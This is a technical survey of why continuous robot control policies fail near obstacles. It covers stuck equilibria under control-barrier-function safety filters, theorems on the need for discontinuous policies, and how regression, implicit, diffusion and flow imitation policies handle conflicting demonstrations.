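The left side is dh/dt. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 10h. The inequality allows h to fall quickly well inside the safe region, but not to fall at all at the boundary, where h = 0. If every safe state has a command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function. It is a strict one if every safe state has a command that makes the left side strictly greater than the right.

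Let k(x) be the nominal command, which comes from a policy designed without regard to the obstacle. At each state, the filter sends the command u that minimises |u − k(x)|² subject to the inequality. This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. With a single constraint, the solution has a formula. Let

η = ∇h·(f + gk) + α(h)

If η is zero or positive, the nominal command is acceptable and the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter sends

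u = k − η gᵀ∇h / |gᵀ∇h|²

which is the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give a slightly more general form of this formula. They also point out that the filtered command is locally Lipschitz if h is strict and the nominal policy is Lipschitz. A filter behind a continuous network therefore produces another continuous memoryless policy, to which the impossibility theorems still apply.

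### A point robot behind a disc

A point robot moves in the plane with dx/dt = u, and the nominal command u = −x drives it straight to the origin. A disc of radius 1.5 centred at c = (0, 3) is in the way. Let h = ½|x − c|² − ½(1.5)², so ∇h = x − c, and let α(h) = 10h.

A robot that starts at (0, 6) heads straight down towards the disc. When it is 0.59 from the disc, the nominal command begins to reduce h faster than the constraint allows, and the filter slows the robot. From then on dh/dt = −10h, so the robot approaches the point (0, 4.5), on the side of the disc away from the goal, and never gets past it. The nominal command there is (0, −4.5), which points straight into the disc, so the filter cancels all of it.

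At other points on that side of the disc, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the disc, so the robot slides along the edge. If φ is the robot's angle around the disc, measured from the stuck point at (0, 4.5), then dφ/dt = 2 sin φ. The robot moves away from the stuck point and leaves the disc at φ = 120 degrees, where the straight line to the origin no longer crosses the disc. If it starts on the edge one degree from the stuck point, it takes 2.6 seconds to reach 120 degrees. The stuck point is a saddle, and the robot gets stuck only if it starts on the vertical line above the disc.

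By the basin theorem, any continuous policy must fail from some start here, because the free space has a hole. A discontinuous nominal policy can avoid the stall. Suppose it adds a sideways push above the disc's centre, to the right for x₁ ≥ 0 and to the left for x₁ < 0. At (0, 4.5) the filter removes the downward part of the command and keeps the push, so the robot gets round the disc. Every point on the line x₁ = 0 above the disc is then a critical point, where measurement noise can cause chattering.

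Mestres and colleagues prove that stuck equilibria of a filtered system lie on the boundary of the safe region if the target is the nominal system's only equilibrium. Wherever the filter changes the command, dh/dt = −α(h). At an equilibrium dh/dt = 0, so α(h) = 0 and therefore h = 0, which is the boundary. The positions of these equilibria do not depend on α or on which barrier function describes the safe region.

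In a plain filter, adjusting α, even while the controller is running, can therefore change the robot's route to the boundary but does not remove the stuck equilibrium. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a controller that uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict how long the robot will be stuck and adjusts α as it runs to shorten that time. The same paper derives conditions for stuck equilibria among several obstacles, including overlapping ones.

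### When the stuck equilibrium attracts

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a related design that has no separate nominal policy. It uses a control-Lyapunov function V, and the program chooses the command u and an extra number w to minimise |u|² + pw², subject to the barrier constraint and

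∇V·(f + gu) ≤ −γ(V) + w

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0 and p is a positive constant. The barrier constraint is strict, but V may fall more slowly than γ(V), or even rise, at a cost of pw². Without this relaxation, the two constraints could conflict and leave the program without a solution.

For dx/dt = u, the robot gets stuck at points on the obstacle's edge where ∇V = c∇h for some positive c. Reis and colleagues prove that such a point attracts nearby states if H_V − cH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h.

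Their example uses the disc described above and V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²). At (0, 4.5), ∇V = (0, 4.5) and ∇h = (0, 1.5), so c = 3. The matrix H_V − cH_h is diagonal with entries 3 and −2, so it is not positive definite, yet the point attracts nearby trajectories. In the proof, only directions along the obstacle's edge matter, because the barrier constraint already makes motion perpendicular to the edge converge. The entry for motion along the edge is 3. With V = ½|x|², it would be 1 − 3 = −2, and the point would be a saddle.

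The elongated V penalises sideways motion heavily. A robot that slides away from the top of the disc increases 6x₁² by more than it reduces x₂², until it is 66 degrees from the top. The two points at that angle, about (±1.37, 3.6), are saddles. A robot on the arc between them slides back to the top, so the starting points that lead to failure now fill a region of positive area. In the simulations, even a trajectory from (4, 4) ended at the stuck point. The same comparison of curvatures decides whether a wall traps a robot that slides along it.

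The relaxation can also cause failures with no obstacle present. Take dx/dt = x + u with V = ½x², γ(V) = V and p = 5. The program's command is u = −1.5x³/(0.2 + x²), which is too weak near the target, so the system settles 0.63 away from it. Raising p to 500 reduces the distance to 0.063. The continuous law u = −2x stabilises the target exactly, so continuity does not cause this error. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates every possible equilibrium of such programs for general affine systems and proposes a modified program.

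### Counting the stuck equilibria

For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that if every stuck equilibrium of a filtered system is either a saddle or an attracting point, there is one more saddle than attracting points, so the total is odd. For example, the disc has one saddle under u = −x, and two saddles and one attracting point under u = (−6x₁, −x₂).

Their classification for round obstacles also shows that, under u = (−λx₁, −x₂), the top of this disc is a saddle for λ between 0 and 3 and attracts for λ above 3. The laws (−6x₁, −x₂) and (−x₁, −6x₂) have the same two convergence rates without the obstacle, but only the first traps the robot, so these rates alone do not determine whether a law traps it. When the robot can push in every direction and the obstacle is round, a designer can always find a linear nominal law whose only stuck equilibrium is a saddle.

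Mestres and colleagues construct an example with two state variables, one command and a hook-shaped obstacle in which every linear stabilising law leaves an attracting stuck equilibrium. A nonlinear law might still avoid this.

A filter can trap a robot even when topology doesn't require a trap. In another of their examples, the safe region is a disc of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), and the nominal law is u = (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂). This law stabilises the origin, but at (3, 3), on the edge of the region, it points straight outwards, and the filtered system has an attracting equilibrium there. The law u = −x keeps the robot inside the region and brings it to the origin from every starting point in it. Another way to avoid the trap is to shrink the safe region to a set V ≤ c, where V is a Lyapunov function of the nominal system, because the filter then never has to act.

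Mestres and colleagues state that, for every bounded connected safe region, the theorem gives an even number of stuck equilibria, half of them saddles. This count is right only for regions without holes. For example, under u = −x, a round room centred on the target with a free-standing pillar has a single stuck equilibrium, behind the pillar.

A steep enough α rules out motions that circle forever in the plane, but it may not do so in three dimensions. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the target. The filtered system has a circular orbit on the ball's surface for every choice of α. Nearby motion along the surface leads away from the orbit on both sides, so a robot is unlikely to follow it for long. But the orbit encloses a cap of the surface from which the robot slides to an attracting stuck equilibrium.

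### Attempts to remove them

Reis and colleagues proposed rotating the elongated function V as the robot moves. Their controller stores a rotation Q, uses V(Qx) in place of V(x), and adds a constraint that keeps ∇V and ∇h from lining up near the obstacle. They prove that no equilibrium remains on the obstacle's edge. In simulation, the robot reached the origin from every starting point they had used before.

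A continuous memory that always starts from the same value, such as the stored rotation, does not remove the topological obstruction. So either the robot still fails from some starting point, though not by stopping on the edge, or the program's command jumps somewhere.

Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, show that a robot can move back and forth or in circles near an obstacle forever, even when there is no equilibrium. They call this dysfunctional circulation and report that earlier remedies, including the rotating V, remain prone to it around concave obstacles.

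Their own filter adds a constraint that guides the robot along the obstacle's surface. One version reduces the number of equilibria where the robot gets stuck at star-shaped obstacles, and another eliminates them for concave obstacles of any shape. They proved convergence to the target under stated assumptions and tested the method in simulation and on real robots, including among moving people. The method requires a robot small enough to treat as a point and accurate information about nearby obstacle boundaries.

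The basin theorem covers only continuous memoryless laws, so this result does not contradict it. Xue and Figueroa's convergence proof uses a hybrid Lyapunov function, which suits a controller that switches. They acknowledge that the geometric methods they build on can produce discontinuous or rapidly varying commands.

For a ball-shaped obstacle in three dimensions, the "hairy ball" theorem adds the restriction that every continuous field of velocities along its surface is zero somewhere. Xue and Figueroa note that Fourie and colleagues used this theorem in 2024 to show that an older guidance method could not avoid its one remaining saddle point.

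### A car that cannot stop

A filter can replace a collision with a stall only if the machine can stop. The car on the road always moves forward, and its controller sets only the sideways velocity. Suppose the unsafe region around the obstacle has a smooth edge. At the first point of this region along the road, ∇h points straight backward, so steering has no effect on h and the forward motion reduces it. No command satisfies the strict inequality there, so no strict control barrier function exists for any bounded unsafe region on this road.

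The designer can extend the unsafe region to the right-hand edge of the road, so the filter always sends the car past the obstacle on the left. For the car to use both sides, the policy has to choose one before the filter can help.

### Zou and colleagues' two theorems

Zou and colleagues derived two theorems about this choice. In their simulations, a car and a mobile robot hit an obstacle when they started near the centre. The theorems involve a set of permitted starts, a set of safe states and a goal set. A policy is feasible if, from every permitted start, the system stays within the safe states and is in the goal set at a fixed time T.

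They mainly study the reachable tuple, the set of all pairs (x, t) such that the system can be in state x at time t after some permitted start. They call a set contractible if every closed loop in it can shrink continuously to a point through safe states, even if the loop leaves the set along the way. In ordinary topology, the word means that the whole set can shrink continuously to a point within itself.

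The central lemma is that if a policy is Lipschitz and feasible, and the goal set is contractible, then the reachable tuple is contractible too. The proof starts with any loop of pairs (x, t) in the reachable tuple. Each point on the loop follows the closed-loop dynamics until time T. The points still form a loop at each stage because the motion is continuous, and this loop never touches the obstacle because the policy is safe. At time T the loop lies in the goal set, where it can shrink to a point.

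The infeasibility theorem follows from the lemma. Suppose the permitted starting points include a loop around a pillar. With t = 0 attached to each point, this loop belongs to the reachable tuple, so if a feasible continuous policy existed, the loop could shrink to a point without crossing the pillar. No loop around a pillar can do this, so no feasible continuous policy exists.

The suboptimality theorem applies when all the starts lie on one side of the obstacle, as on a road. Suppose the best route passes the obstacle on the left from start a and on the right from start b. A loop then runs from a to the goal along the first route, across the goal set, back along the second route to b, and through the permitted starts to a. This loop surrounds the obstacle, so the reachable tuple is not contractible and no continuous policy can produce both routes safely. A continuous policy that always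 passes on the left, or always on the right, may still be feasible.

The abstract blurs this distinction by stating that a feasible policy must be discontinuous whenever the obstacle-free space is not simply connected, meaning that it contains a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point. But one of the paper's illustrations shows a feasible continuous policy in such a space. The infeasibility theorem requires the starting states to surround the obstacle.

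The theorems also fail to cover some obstructions. For example, a drone's permitted starting positions might form a sphere around a ball-shaped obstacle in mid-air. Every loop on this sphere can shrink to a point without crossing the ball, so the set counts as contractible and the infeasibility theorem does not apply. Yet no continuous policy can bring the drone safely to a small, obstacle-free goal region from all these positions, because the sphere as a whole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the ball. The same proof with spheres in place of loops covers this case.

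### A policy that selects one of two components

To allow a jump, Zou and colleagues developed multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), an algorithm whose network outputs a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, each with a gate probability. When the policy runs, the command is the mean of the component with the higher gate probability. The command can therefore jump where the two gate probabilities are equal, even if the components overlap so much that the mixture has a single peak.

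Training must keep the two components apart. The algorithm estimates the future reward Q(x, u) of each command and defines a target distribution proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is a positive number. Near the dividing line, this distribution has one peak for steering left and another for steering right. The policy's loss is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. The reverse divergence averages over the policy's own commands, so it penalises commands with low reward but tends to make the policy settle on one peak. The forward divergence, whose weight falls from 1 to 0 during training, averages over the target's commands, so it penalises a policy that misses a peak.

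Spectral normalisation also keeps the network's Lipschitz constant below a set limit. This discourages each component from approximating a jump with a steep ramp, so that the abrupt change comes from switching between components. The training reward includes a large fixed penalty for collisions.

Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) and with DSAC, a variant of SAC that learns a distribution of future rewards. SAC and DSAC both produce continuous policies. In the Bypass task, the car has to get round a stationary obstacle on its path and return to the path. In the Encounter task, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car has to stay on its path and either accelerate to pass in front or brake to give way. The continuous policies interpolated between accelerating and braking, as they did with steering.

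MUPO and DSAC reached similarly high average returns, both above SAC's, and both seemed to satisfy the constraints from randomly chosen starts, so the usual measures did not reveal the problem. Zou and colleagues then started the Bypass car exactly at the centre and 0.01 metres to either side. Across these starts, MUPO switched abruptly from one side of the obstacle to the other, while DSAC's steering changed gradually, which led to constraint violations.

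With MUPO, the real robot, a Geekplus M200, got around the obstacle from every starting position Zou and colleagues tried, including the middle, where the continuous policy had failed. They do not report the number of runs, so the test shows that the continuous policy can fail but does not measure how often either policy fails.

### How rare and how new

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that failures are rare but argue that even a small probability matters where safety is critical. If the failing band is one centimetre wide and the starts are spread evenly over four metres, one run in 400 fails, and there is a 78 per cent chance that 100 test runs will include no failure.

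In Bypass, the obstacle stands on the path that the car has to follow. A car that has followed its path well therefore arrives close to the dividing line, which makes the failing states among the most likely. Uniformly random starts understate this danger. They may be a fair model in Encounter, where the outcome depends on the timing of an unrelated vehicle.

The claim to novelty is weaker. Zou and colleagues claim to be the first to identify the mechanism behind such jumps, and they kept that claim in their revised abstract of 28 March 2024. Mestres and colleagues credit Koditschek with proving in 1987 that no safe continuous law can stabilise a target from every starting point around a bounded obstacle. Sontag described the dog behind its obstacle in 1999, and in 2022 de Priester and colleagues showed reinforcement-learning policies failing on a circle and at a roadside choice. In 2021,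 Kvalheim and Koditschek cited twenty papers, the oldest from 1991, on the discontinuous, hybrid and time-varying laws that control theorists use when continuous ones fail. Zou and colleagues cite none of this work.

Unlike the older theorems, theirs require only safe arrival at a fixed time, not stability or an equilibrium at the goal, so they apply directly to a car that drives past an obstacle and keeps going. The suboptimality theorem also separates tasks that no continuous policy can solve from tasks that a continuous policy can solve only by a detour. The training algorithm is also a contribution, as is the evidence that ordinary safe reinforcement learning encounters the problem.

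MUPO's policy does not interpolate between left and right, but it is memoryless, so measurement noise can still make the car chatter at the dividing line. Zou and colleagues did not test the policy with added noise.

A designer could add hysteresis to the gate, for instance by having the controller store the selected component and change it only when the other's gate probability exceeds 0.7. How much noise this tolerates depends on how sharply the gate changes. If the probability of steering right is 1/(1 + e^(−sy)) at sideways position y, the regions where each component can stay selected overlap by 1.69/s. With s = 50 per metre, the overlap is 3.4 centimetres, enough for errors of up to 1.7 centimetres. With s = 500, it is only 3.4 millimetres, and an error of one centimetre could again make the robot alternate between left and right.

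## Imitation learning and sampled actions, 2021 to 2026

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. In behavioural cloning, a person steers the robot through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's commands from the robot's sensor readings. The obvious training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated commands, but it can teach a robot to drive straight at an obstacle.

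Suppose that at some position a fraction p of the demonstrators steer right (u = +1) and the rest steer left (u = −1). The expected squared error of a predicted command u is p(u − 1)² + (1 − p)(u + 1)², which is lowest at u = 2p − 1. If half steer each way, the best prediction is 0, a command nobody demonstrated. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with this loss on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policy followed the invalid average path in all four tasks and never succeeded.

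### Conflicting demonstrations and laws that jump

Averaging conflicting demonstrations is a different problem from a continuous network's inability to represent a jump. Demonstrations conflict if they contain several good commands for the same state. A demonstrator who always passes an obstacle on the nearer side gives only one command per state, but that command jumps at the centre line.

When demonstrations conflict, a larger network or more data does not help, because their average exactly minimises the loss. When the demonstrator's law has a jump but no demonstrations conflict, a steeper network approximates the law more closely and fails only in a thin band around the jump. In the road example, deleting every demonstration that passes on the right removes both the conflict and the jump. In the circle example, a law that stabilises the target has to jump even if no two demonstrations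 conflict.

The two cases are hard to tell apart in recorded data. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) point out that robot observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrations seldom contain nearly the same observation. If some demonstrations go left and others go right, a network can then fit them all with a single steep law that switches between the two directions.

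Conflicts can also be brief, because the robot's movement soon shows which option the demonstrator chose. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) drew 200 commands from a learned policy at each moment of a simulated kitchen task. Just after the robot finished with the kettle, the commands formed two clusters, one for each possible next task. Nine time steps later, they formed only one.

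### The lowest point of a learned energy

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) replaced direct prediction with a learned energy E(x, u). Training lowers the energy of demonstrated commands relative to randomly generated alternatives. At run time, the policy searches for the command with the lowest energy, for example by comparing many random candidates.

Their proof that the minimiser can jump uses the distance to the graph of the desired law. On the road, this graph consists of two half-lines, u = −1 for y ≤ 0 and u = +1 for y ≥ 0. Let E(y, u) be the distance from the point (y, u) to the nearer half-line. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, yet its minimiser jumps from −1 to +1 at y = 0. The network representing the energy therefore need not be steep.

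The construction also tolerates errors. If the learned energy is within δ of E everywhere, its minimiser lies within 2δ of the graph. Near the centre line, the policy may pick the wrong side, but it never picks a command near zero, because (0, 0) is one unit away from the graph.

To study jumps without conflicting demonstrations, Florence and colleagues used a particle that had to reach one goal and then switch to another. With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies succeeded 95 per cent of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while squared-error policies reached that rate only in up to 8. They also tested a real robot arm that pushed blocks on a table, with 60 trials per method on each task:

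| Task | Implicit policy, success (%) | Squared-error policy, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, into assigned places | 85.0 | 35.0 |
| Push both blocks into either place, in either order | 88.3 | 55.0 |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of tolerance | 83.3 | 6.7 |
| Sort four blue from four yellow blocks | 48.3 | 19.6 |

Conflicting demonstrations do not explain this pattern well, because the gap was larger when the order was fixed than when the demonstrators could choose it, and it was largest in the precise insertion task. Researchers have since shifted from implicit policies toward methods that are easier to train. Implicit policies are also memoryless, so they can chatter.

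### Diffusion and flow policies

A diffusion policy generates a command from random numbers, here called the seed. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a network guided by the camera image starts with a Gaussian sample and removes a little noise at each of many steps until a usable sequence of commands remains.

Flow matching is a closely related method. Training draws a seed z and a demonstrated action a, forms the mixture (1 − τ)z + τa for a random τ between 0 and 1, and teaches a network to predict the direction a − z from the mixture, τ and the observation. At run time, the policy starts at z and follows the predicted direction from τ = 0 to τ = 1. The loss is again a squared error, and the network averages over directions. But different seeds follow different paths and can end at different actions, as Jia, An and colleagues (2026) explain in *MARS Policy*.

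In the road example, let p(y) be the fraction of demonstrators who steer right from position y. A flow's paths on a line cannot cross, so a perfectly trained flow maps larger seeds z to larger commands. The policy therefore steers right exactly when z exceeds a threshold, which happens with probability p(y). As y increases, the threshold falls and probability shifts smoothly from steering left to steering right. The distribution of commands changes continuously with y, although no sampled command is near zero.

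A real network replaces the jump at the threshold with a ramp. Suppose the demonstrators choose sides at random, wherever they start, and the policy outputs u = Lz, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, where z is the seed. The car starts at the centre, one metre from an obstacle one metre wide, moves forward at one metre per second and keeps one seed for the whole run. It collides whenever |z| is below 0.5/L, so the failures come from a narrow range of seeds instead of a narrow range of starting positions. This happens in 4 per cent of runs for L = 10 and in 0.4 per cent for L = 100.

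Datres and colleagues prove a general version. If a policy's action changes by at most L per unit change in the seed, and the valid groups of actions are at least Δ apart, then the number of groups that receive more than a given probability is at most 1 plus a constant times L/Δ. A policy with a small L must therefore either neglect some groups or produce many invalid actions between them. In their two tasks with 16 routes, a flow policy found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 47 and 41 per cent of runs. Interpolating between seeds that led to different routes gave invalid paths about half the time.

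Training can also eliminate one of the options. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. The block started half a turn away from its target, and every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image. Each of ten trained policies still favoured one direction, using it in 97.6 per cent of runs on average, and eight never used the other direction in 50 runs. The favoured direction varied between training runs. A denoiser computed exactly from the demonstrations produced both directions about equally often, so the bias came from training and not from diffusion itself.

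Zhang and colleagues blame the random pairing of seeds with demonstrations, which makes the network average over both directions while the noise is strong. They instead match seeds to nearby demonstrations within each batch. On three simulated tasks with two options, this made the policy choose the neglected option 6 to 14.6 times as often. That option is useful when something blocks the preferred one.

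### One seed, one continuous law

With a fixed seed, a flow policy is an ordinary feedback law. Suppose the predicted direction changes by at most L per unit change in either the observation or the partly formed action. Two runs with the same seed and observations a distance d apart then produce actions at most (e^L − 1)d apart, so the action is a Lipschitz function of the observation. The same holds for a diffusion policy if the seed includes the random numbers added at later steps.

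The impossibility theorems therefore apply to each seed separately. On the circle, every seed whose law stabilises the target has its own equilibrium away from the target, where the system gets stuck. In the road example, if a seed sends the car left from some positions and right from others, it has its own band of starting positions that lead to a collision.

The position of the band depends on the seed. Suppose p(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−5y)), with y in metres and positive to the right. With seed z = 0, the policy switches sides at the centre line. With z = 1 it switches 33 centimetres to the left of the line, and with z = −1 it switches 33 centimetres to the right. If the policy draws one seed at the start of each run and keeps it, many starting positions lead to failure with a small probability, but no starting position leads to failure every time.

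Fixed seeds are used in practice. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes improving a trained policy without changing its weights, by searching for one seed that raises its average reward and using that seed every time. On the circle, such a search can move the stuck equilibrium away from the usual starting points but cannot remove it.

### A new seed for every command

A robot that can stop may get stuck at a state where one seed gives a zero command. Drawing a new seed usually gives a different command, so the robot soon moves away. But it may then move back and forth, because consecutive seeds can send it toward opposite sides.

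In the road example, suppose the car starts at the centre and steers right with the probability p(y) given above, at full speed either way. It draws a new command at fixed intervals, and it clears the obstacle if it is at least half a metre from the centre line after one second. The collision rate depends strongly on how long the car holds each command:

| Time each sampled command lasts (seconds) | Runs that end in a collision |
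|---|---|
| 0.001 | more than 99% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 1 | none |

When the policy redraws its command very quickly, the random commands average out and the car follows their mean, 2p(y) − 1. Squared-error regression would have learned the same command. A policy can therefore reproduce the demonstrators' choices perfectly at every state and still drive like a policy that averages them.

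How long the dithering lasts also depends on how far the car must move to one side before the policy consistently steers that way. With the p(y) above, a car 5 centimetres to the right of the centre steers right only 56 per cent of the time. If p(y) were ten times as steep, the car would steer right 92 per cent of the time, and the dithering would usually end within one or two steps.

### Action chunks as short memory

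Diffusion Policy keeps to one course of action by generating a chunk, a sequence of future commands, and executing several of them before taking a new observation. Chi and colleagues cite this consistency as a reason for predicting sequences. In their Push-T example, the robot can go round the block on either side, and a policy that samples each command independently can alternate between sides. Their policy used both sides across runs but kept to one side within each run. Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the use of both sides is not guaranteed.

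A chunk is a form of memory, like a held command, but unlike a controller with hysteresis, the policy does not retain its choice after the chunk ends. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), executing only a short part of each chunk makes jumps between options more likely, while executing a long part makes the robot slower to respond. Blending overlapping chunks smooths the movement but produces poor actions, since averaging a left turn and a right turn sends the robot straight ahead.

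*SEAM* (2026) traces the jumps between consecutive chunks to their independent seeds, which can produce incompatible strategies even when the observation has hardly changed. Two methods carry the choice of strategy from one chunk to the next. Real-time chunking, as described in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), conditions each new chunk on the commands the robot is already certain to execute. Bidirectional decoding samples several chunks and weighs how well each agrees with earlier decisions against how well it responds to new observations.

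Jia and colleagues' policy starts the flow from a weighted mixture of the robot's recent actions and random noise. A small network sets the weights and learns to add a lot of noise where demonstrations with similar histories diverge, and little elsewhere. In four real-world tasks, this raised the success rate by 16.67 per cent over ordinary flow matching and cut the computing delay by 83.2 per cent.

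Chunks do not help a policy that always uses the same seed, because the state at the end of a chunk is still a continuous function of the state at its beginning. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that chunks also do not prevent averaging, because regression can average whole sequences just as it averages single commands.

### Does multimodality explain the success of generative policies?

Roboticists call a set of demonstrations multimodal if the commands for one observation form several separate groups. Chi and colleagues said that a key advantage of diffusion policies is their ability to represent such groups. Diffusion policies beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9 per cent across 15 tasks, but Pan and colleagues dispute that this ability explains the improvement.

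One study compared flow policies with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same modern network designs for both. Earlier comparisons had often used such designs only for the generative policy. Flow policies led by more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision. One was Tool-Hang, in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. On Push-T, a standard example of multimodality, the two methods performed about equally well.

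Pan and colleagues then replaced the random seed of trained flow policies with zero, or averaged the actions from 64 seeds. On Tool-Hang, the success rate was 80 per cent with random seeds, 78 per cent with a zero seed and 76 per cent with averaged actions. On Push-T and a kitchen task, the three success rates differed by at most two percentage points. Averaging should have sharply reduced the success rates if the policies had been choosing between left and right.

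This test examines the trained policies, not the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' policies would probably pass it too, although their data contained both directions in equal numbers. Datres and colleagues looked for separate groups in the data itself. On five standard simulated benchmarks, including Push-T, they found averages of 1.0 to 1.23 groups per observation. Most of these benchmarks therefore hardly test whether a policy can handle conflicting demonstrations.

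Pan and colleagues also collected new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a flow policy with a zero seed, which gives only one action per observation. Training on these demonstrations reduced flow's lead over regression from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). Pan and colleagues conclude that multimodality cannot explain the whole lead. But more than half of it disappeared, so conflicting actions in the original demonstrations may explain part of it, unless the new demonstrations were easier for regression for some other reason.

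Flow policies also do not seem to benefit from approximating jumps more closely. Pan and colleagues prove that if the actions for each observation form a single, suitably concentrated group, a flow with a fixed seed can be only moderately steeper as a function of the observation than its network. In their measurements, flow policies were less steep than regression policies (0.45 against 0.90 on Push-T).

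Their own explanation is that flow policies refine an action in several steps, each supervised in training with noise added to its input. To test this, they built the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which makes a first prediction, corrects it once, and uses noise only in training. On ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, MIP succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time, flow 81.6 and regression 78.0. The reason refinement helps is unknown. MIP is deterministic, and its command varies continuously with the observation, so it cannot solve a task that requires the command to jump.

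Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*. They found that prediction errors on robot data vary greatly in size between observations and include many extreme values. With squared error, the observations with the largest errors dominate training. In their alternative, the model also predicts the typical size of its error for each observation, and the loss assumes that errors follow a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, which reduces the influence of unusually large ones. On the humanoid benchmark RoboCasa-GR1, a pretrained model fine-tuned with this loss had a success rate of 50.0 per cent, against 42.3 per cent with flow matching and 35.6 per cent with squared error.

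A policy trained with the new loss still averages commands. If −1 and +1 are equally common, the loss is lowest at u = 0 under the setting that Zhou and colleagues recommend. They acknowledge that the method cannot represent several groups of actions and suggest it for tasks with limited multimodality.

When demonstrations do conflict, the choice of policy matters a great deal. Datres and colleagues had a surgical robot learn two ways to grasp tissue. Regression averaged the two and never succeeded. One of the generative policies collapsed to a single way of grasping but still succeeded 85 per cent of the time, since a robot needs more than one good action only if conditions change.

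### A smooth imitator can fail with a single expert

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a reason to use complex policies even when the demonstrations don't conflict and the expert's law has no jump. They construct stable systems with smooth, deterministic experts for which every smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations.

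The imitator fails because it cannot learn from the demonstrations how the system responds to small deviations. In a simplified version, the state follows x(t+1) = sρx(t) + u(t), where ρ = 1.5 is known but the sign s may be +1 or −1. Near zero, a smooth law that leaves x = 0 at rest is approximately u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.5 or k − 1.5, depending on s. For every k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.5 or more, and for that sign an error of 0.001 grows to more than 3 within 20 steps.

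A policy can solve this problem if it is non-smooth, randomized or dependent on more than the current state. A policy with a clock can alternate between u = −1.5x and u = +1.5x. One of the two cancels the deviation exactly, whatever the sign, so the state is zero after at most two steps. Choosing between the two at random also works with high probability, as does a deterministic law that switches between them ever more often as x approaches zero. A linear law would be enough if the controller knew the sign, so the obstacle here is missing information. On the circle, a continuous law fails even with full knowledge of the system.

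In simulations of one such system, squared-error regression did worst. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further with chunks of four or eight actions. But sending no command beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself. The example is a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavioural cloning works if the demonstrations cover the surrounding states well enough.

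### How robot policies choose actions in 2026

Several leading robot models sample their actions by flow matching. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three of them: π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7 and Cosmos 3 from Nvidia. Each turns camera images and an instruction into a chunk of commands. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes chunking as standard. According to *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), most such policies execute a preset number of actions before planning again. Newer policies adjust that number to the situation.

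Other models predict commands directly or generate them as discrete tokens. Generating tokens lets the command jump, as with other heads that select from a list. *Physical AI* cites OpenVLA-OFT as an example of direct prediction. OpenVLA-OFT minimises the absolute error instead of the squared error. If a fraction p of the demonstrators steer right (+1) and the rest steer left (−1), the absolute error is lowest at +1 when p is above one half and at −1 when it is below. The ideal prediction is therefore the majority's choice instead of the average. It jumps where the majority changes, and a continuous network has to replace that jump with a ramp.

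Direct prediction is faster than sampling. On the same graphics card, the smaller version of Cosmos 3 took 1.27 seconds to generate a chunk by flow matching in 30 steps, and 0.07 seconds with Zhou and colleagues' single-pass method. Switching to the single-pass method lets a robot react much sooner, but it replaces sampled actions with a single continuous feedback law. If the task has a critical point, every run that starts there receives the same compromise between left and right.
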